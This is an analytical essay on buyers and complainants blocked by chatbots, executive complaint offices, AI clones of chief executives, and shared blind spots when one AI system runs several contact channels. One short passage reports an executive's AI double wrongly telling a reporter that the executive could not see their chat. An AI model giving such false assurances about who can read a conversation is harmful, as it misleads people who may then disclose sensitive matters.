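No study appears to have examined what happens when a business buyer is ready to talk to a person but has to get past a chatbot first. The closest evidence is that online shoppers bought nearly a fifth less often when nobody answered their questions. Other reactions to chatbots in sales enquiries have to be inferred from evidence on customer support.

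As in support, buyers with unusual needs are the most likely to get stuck. A bot can quote the standard price for 10 software licences but may have no answer for a hospital group that wants 4,000 licences, its own security terms and a delayed start. If the bot also picks out promising leads, it may rank this buyer below someone who fits the usual pattern. Unlike an existing client, a new buyer has no account manager to ring and is probably considering two other suppliers.

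A supplier has much less to gain from blocking such a buyer than a bank has from blocking a refund. Suppose the supplier wins one in 10 serious enquiries and earns $20,000 from each contract, so an enquiry is worth $2,000 on average. If keeping the buyer with the bot saves $100 of a salesperson's time, the supplier is worse off if it loses more than 5% of its sales as a result. The bank in the earlier example could lose 23% of its customers before it stopped profiting from unpaid refunds.

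Firms are therefore less likely to make their salespeople hard to reach on purpose, but they could easily do it by accident. Someone with a complaint may contact the firm again, post on social media or close an account. A buyer who gives up has no account to close, and the chat raises the containment rate because it ended without a transfer.

The supplier would also struggle to discover its mistake. It could run the test suggested earlier for a bank and connect a random half of serious enquirers straight to a person, but it would need about 55,000 enquiries in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the bot had lost it 5% of its sales. With 500 in each group, it could reliably detect only a loss of nearly half its sales.

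## Reaching executives in a firm that automates its contacts

A customer or buyer who can't get help from a chatbot may write to the firm's chief executive. Few studies directly examine what happens next. In the closest experiment, employees judged answers that might have come from an AI copy of their boss. Most other evidence consists of press reports about a handful of companies. Claims about how customers would react are therefore extrapolated from evidence about employees, students and reporters, or about customer support.

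### Who writes to the top

The bank customer who is short $40 writes to the chief executive because everyone else has refused or failed to answer. Others write for different reasons: a large buyer wants a commitment that a salesperson can't make, a supplier is chasing an unpaid invoice, an investor doubts the strategy, and a journalist needs a comment by six o'clock. Occasionally a stranger writes to report that the bank's app shows customers each other's statements.

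Many of these people have another route, since large firms usually have a press office and an investor relations team, and established buyers have an account manager. The customer with a failed complaint and the stranger with a security problem are the most likely to have no other route. Their messages are also easy to dismiss, because the complaint matches a case the bank has already closed, and an email from an unknown sender with a technical attachment closely resembles phishing.

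### How executive complaint offices work

Chief executives of large firms rarely handle the complaints sent to them themselves. An assistant or a small team, often called something like "executive customer relations", reads the letters and emails and gives each serious complaint to one person. That person can typically see records from several departments, ask a manager for an exception and approve a larger refund than first-line staff can. The reply may still go out in the chief executive's name.

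In Dukes and Zhu's model, this office would be another level of service above the manager, and the extra hassle would be finding out that it exists. One reason for firms to pay for it is that a customer who has written to the chief executive may next go to a regulator, a newspaper or a court, any of which would cost the bank more than $40.

Executives also learn from the letters what is going wrong. When Jeff Bezos ran Amazon, he was known for forwarding customers' emails to the executive responsible, adding only a question mark. An executive who sees only a summary of such emails cannot notice what the summary left out.

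Firms rarely publish how many complaints their executive offices receive or how many earlier decisions those offices reverse, so it is hard to say how often writing to an executive works. People who got their money back are also more likely to describe their experience. The reversal rate would be useful to the firm because, if the office overturns most of the refusals it reviews, first-line service is probably turning down many valid claims from people who never write.

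Writing to executives works only if few people do it, but AI tools that find the address and draft the letter make it easy for many more to do so.

### The case for filtering

Executives have too much to read. Electronic communication takes up about a quarter of a typical chief executive's time, according to the blog post *How Would We Feel If The CEO We Thought We Were Talking*. That is 15 hours in a 60-hour week.

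AI has also made it almost free to write a sales pitch that looks personal. *These 2 kinds of employees are emerging in the AI-generated ‘workslop’ era* (Coacci, 2025) gives some evidence of the wider problem. It describes a survey in which 40% of workers had come across "workslop", poor AI-generated work content, in the past month, and 15% of workplace content fitted the description. These figures cover material that circulates at work, so they don't show how many more pitches executives receive.

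An invented example shows how message volume affects people with urgent messages. An executive inbox gets 1,000 messages a day, 10 of them urgent. A filter lets through eight of the urgent messages and 5% of the rest, so staff read about 58. If AI-written outreach doubles the number of non-urgent messages, staff have to read 107 to find the same eight. If they only have time for 58, they must make the filter stricter, which will probably block more of the urgent messages too.

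Filtering is therefore reasonable, and a firm with a full inbox may have no alternative, but it has become harder to do well. A long, careful letter used to be a sign that the writer had a serious problem, because few people would spend an evening on a trivial one. Now anyone can easily produce such a letter, so the firm has to judge whether the facts in it are serious.

### The Wade test

An executive can also have AI write the answers. In *The Wade Test*, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) examined whether employees could tell AI answers from an executive's and whether the difference mattered to them. They worked with a technology company of 800 employees and named the test after its chief executive.

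According to the blog post, the researchers trained a language model on the chief executive's internal and external messages, including emails and Slack chats. They chose 10 of the 148 questions from a recent session with new employees and got answers from both the executive and the AI. They then invited all 800 employees to work out who had written each answer, and 105 took part.

Participants correctly identified whether an answer came from the executive or the AI 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They attributed 57% of the AI's answers to the AI, but also about 39% of the executive's. (The paper's abstract gives 59%, not 57%, for the AI's answers.)

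These mistakes matter because employees found an answer less helpful when they believed the AI had written it, whoever the real author was. An executive who replies personally may therefore not get full credit.

This result alone doesn't prove that suspicion lowered the ratings, since employees may have suspected a machine because the answer was unhelpful. Choudhury and colleagues therefore ran a second study with a general audience, using chief executives' public statements and AI imitations of them. The researchers labelled the answers themselves, sometimes falsely. People rated answers labelled as AI less helpful even when a chief executive had given them, which is much better evidence that the belief itself lowers the ratings.

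Applying this to customers takes some guesswork. About 90% of the employees who took part had been at the company for at least three years and probably knew how their boss wrote. A customer who has never had an email from the bank's chief executive would probably find an imitation harder to spot, especially one from a current model. The employees were also looking for AI, whereas someone opening a reply to a complaint may not think about who wrote it.

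More importantly, the answers in the experiment only gave information. A customer who is waiting for $40 would probably forgive an AI-written email if it said the money was on its way. Similarly, Crolic and colleagues found that angry customers didn't mind a human-like chatbot when it solved their problem.

### When leaders use AI to write

Later research suggests that the amount of AI help matters, as well as the type of message. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* describes a study in which 95% of employees considered a supervisor's message professional when AI had helped only a little, but only 69% to 73% did when the supervisor had relied on it heavily. Employees sometimes took heavy use as a sign of laziness or not caring. Congratulations and motivational messages suffered especially, because they seemed less sincere.

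An apology to a customer is also supposed to be sincere, so it may suffer in the same way. A notice that a refund will arrive on Tuesday probably won't. Both predictions extend a finding about employees to customers, who have no working relationship with the executive.

Readers also differ in how much they care whether a message sounds like AI. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), 64% of participants said they had judged posts partly on this basis. They rated AI-altered posts as less trustworthy than human-written ones, while those who said they hadn't rated the AI-altered posts slightly higher. The correlation was weak, at about −0.18, and the researchers didn't vary how suspicious people were. Still, the result is consistent with the Wade test, where the penalty also depended on what readers believed.

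### Talking to a copy of the boss

Some executives have gone further and released AI versions of themselves. In June 2025, Klarna, which had just begun recruiting service staff again, opened a phone line where customers could talk to an AI version of its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski. The line started in the United States and Sweden and was open to shoppers and merchants, according to Crowdfund Insider's *BNPL Fintech Klarna Opens Direct Line to CEO, Powered by AI* (2025). The AI used a clone of Siemiatkowski's voice, discussed problems with Klarna's products and picked out points for the company to act on. PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski Clones Voice for Customer Service Hotline* reported that he promised complaints would reach the right people in real time.

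Shibu (2025), in *I Called Klarna’s New AI Hotline to Talk to the Company’s ‘CEO’*, found the AI's voice eerily close to the CEO's, though some answers sounded rehearsed. Shibu still thought calling was better than filling in a survey. The comparison is fair for a line that collects feedback, but a reporter trying out a new product isn't in the position of a customer who has lost money. To show that the line helps such customers, Klarna would have to report how many complaints led to a correction.

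Most other stand-ins serve a firm's own staff. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital-currency company Circle, opened an AI version of himself to more than 1,000 employees, who can consult it before bringing something to him, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). This makes it a gatekeeper, although employees can presumably still reach Allaire in person. Meta is building a photorealistic AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to talk to employees, partly so that they feel more connected to the founder (The Irish Times, *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff*, 2026). At Klarna, the marketing chief made a replica for employees who wanted to vent about budget cuts, according to Mattes's *Boss Created An AI Version Of Himself* (2026).

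People's reactions to an executive's AI double seem to depend on what they want from the contact. The podcaster Lenny Rachitsky, who gets many requests for advice, now refers some people to an AI double that has about 100 conversations a day. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered students meetings with his double, but it didn't go well. Shipley told The Straits Times that the students "actually want to meet me."

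These are anecdotes, but the difference makes sense. An AI double can pass on much of what an expert knows about launching a product. But students may also want a professor to remember them, and a customer who writes to a chief executive usually wants someone who can overrule a refusal. Copying a person's voice provides neither. A double would help the customer more if the firm let it approve refunds, but an ordinary chatbot with the same permission would help just as much.

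On 24 April 2026, an AI clone of Sam Sidhu, who runs the American bank Customers Bancorp, read his prepared remarks on a call with analysts for nearly half an hour. Sidhu revealed this only afterwards, then took questions himself. One analyst said she was still recovering from the shock, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. bank CEO lets AI clone take over investor call, surprising analysts* (2026), but she and others then pressed Sidhu for details about revenue, deposits and a bad property loan. Analysts could not ask questions while the clone was speaking, so the episode is weak evidence that they would accept answers from one.

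Executives may use AI for more than speeches. Eric Yuan, who runs the video-calling company Zoom, has talked about fully automating phone calls, meetings and email, according to Burleigh (2026), in *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone lead*. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, asked 13 managers and 10 workers to imagine workplaces where managers delegated this kind of work to AI clones. Participants liked the idea of clones that attended meetings and passed on information, but worried about weaker trust, less informal contact and unclear accountability. These are predictions, since the scenarios were invented.

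Accountability would also be a problem with customers. Kenny Pyle, an analyst at the human resources association SHRM, asks whom an employee should follow if their manager and the chief executive's clone give different advice. A customer could likewise be unsure which answer to rely on if the clone promised a refund and a representative then refused it. A firm would be unwise to argue that it isn't responsible for what its clone says, because a tribunal rejected a similar argument about a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

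A wrong answer from an executive's AI double could do more harm to someone reporting misconduct or a security flaw. According to Futurism, a reporter asked the AI double of Dara Ladjevardian, who runs the digital cloning company Delphi, whether Ladjevardian could see their chat. It wrongly said no, which Ladjevardian blamed on a bug. An employee who believed such an answer might name a colleague or the boss without knowing that the boss could read the chat.

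### Three channels with one blind spot

Writing to the chief executive is useful partly because it gives people a second chance after support has failed. If the firm uses the same AI system to answer all its contacts, that second chance may help much less than it appears to.

Take a bank where support, sales and the executive inbox each wrongly turn away 20% of urgent messages. The stranger who has found the security flaw tries all three. If the channels' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one makes a mistake in the others no more likely, the chance that all three fail is

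0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

If one AI system runs all three channels and mistakes any report with a technical attachment for phishing, it will reject the same report in support, sales and the executive inbox. If every error is shared in this way, all three channels fail together 20% of the time, 25 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Most firms would probably fall in between, even with separate systems, because some messages are hard for anyone to recognise as urgent. If a quarter of urgent messages are unusual, and each channel misses 65% of those but only 5% of the rest, each channel still misses 20% overall. All three channels would miss the same urgent message 6.9% of the time.

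The calculation also assumes that people keep trying. If half of those turned away give up each time, 11.2% never reach anyone, even when the channels' errors are independent.

| Assumptions | Urgent messages in 1,000 that reach nobody |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, and everyone tries all three channels | 8 |
| A quarter of messages are hard for every channel, and everyone tries all three | 69 |
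| Independent errors, but half give up after each refusal | 112 |
| The same blind spot in all three channels | 200 |

All these numbers are invented, but the third row is an important weakness in the argument. If many people give up early, separate systems help less than the comparison between 8 and 200 suggests, and the bank would gain more by improving the first channel.

Two channels can run on the same AI model without making the same mistakes, because the bank may give them different instructions and the sender may explain the problem more clearly the second time. Channels with different models can still fail together if they rely on the same customer record. Once support has marked the $40 complaint as resolved, even an excellent filter on the executive inbox may file the customer's letter under closed cases. A human complaint office can make the same mistake if it only asks support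 what happened.

A single system that handles messages to support, sales and the chief executive could be safer for customers than three separate ones. It can link messages the same person sent to all three within a week, and that pattern is a good reason to have an employee read them. Separate systems would treat each message as the first. But sharing could hurt customers if the firm uses the history to dismiss their cases instead of reopening them.

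### How a firm could test its own channels

A firm can test whether urgent messages get through by sending some to itself. The bank's staff could write 500 realistic messages, including fraud reports, failed complaints, security warnings and enquiries from large buyers, some of them in clumsy English. They would send each message to all three channels from test accounts and record whether it reached a person who could act on it within, say, a day.

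The bank would then multiply the three failure rates and compare the result with the share of messages that failed in all three channels. If each channel misses 20%, about four of the 500 messages would go unread if the errors were independent, and 100 if all three channels missed the same messages. A much smaller test would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

Checking real mail is harder, because urgent messages are rare among those a filter rejects. In the earlier inbox example, the filter rejects about 942 messages a day and two of them are urgent, so staff who read a full day's rejections would find only two mistakes. They should still read some, because the test covers only the emergencies that someone at the bank thought of.

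If too many test messages fail in every channel, the bank can repeat the test with one change at a time. Rewording the messages between channels would show whether a clearer second attempt gets through. Sending them from accounts with no earlier complaint would show whether the filters are rejecting messages because of the sender's record. If neither change helps, the bank could have a different system, or a person, read the same messages and see which ones they catch.
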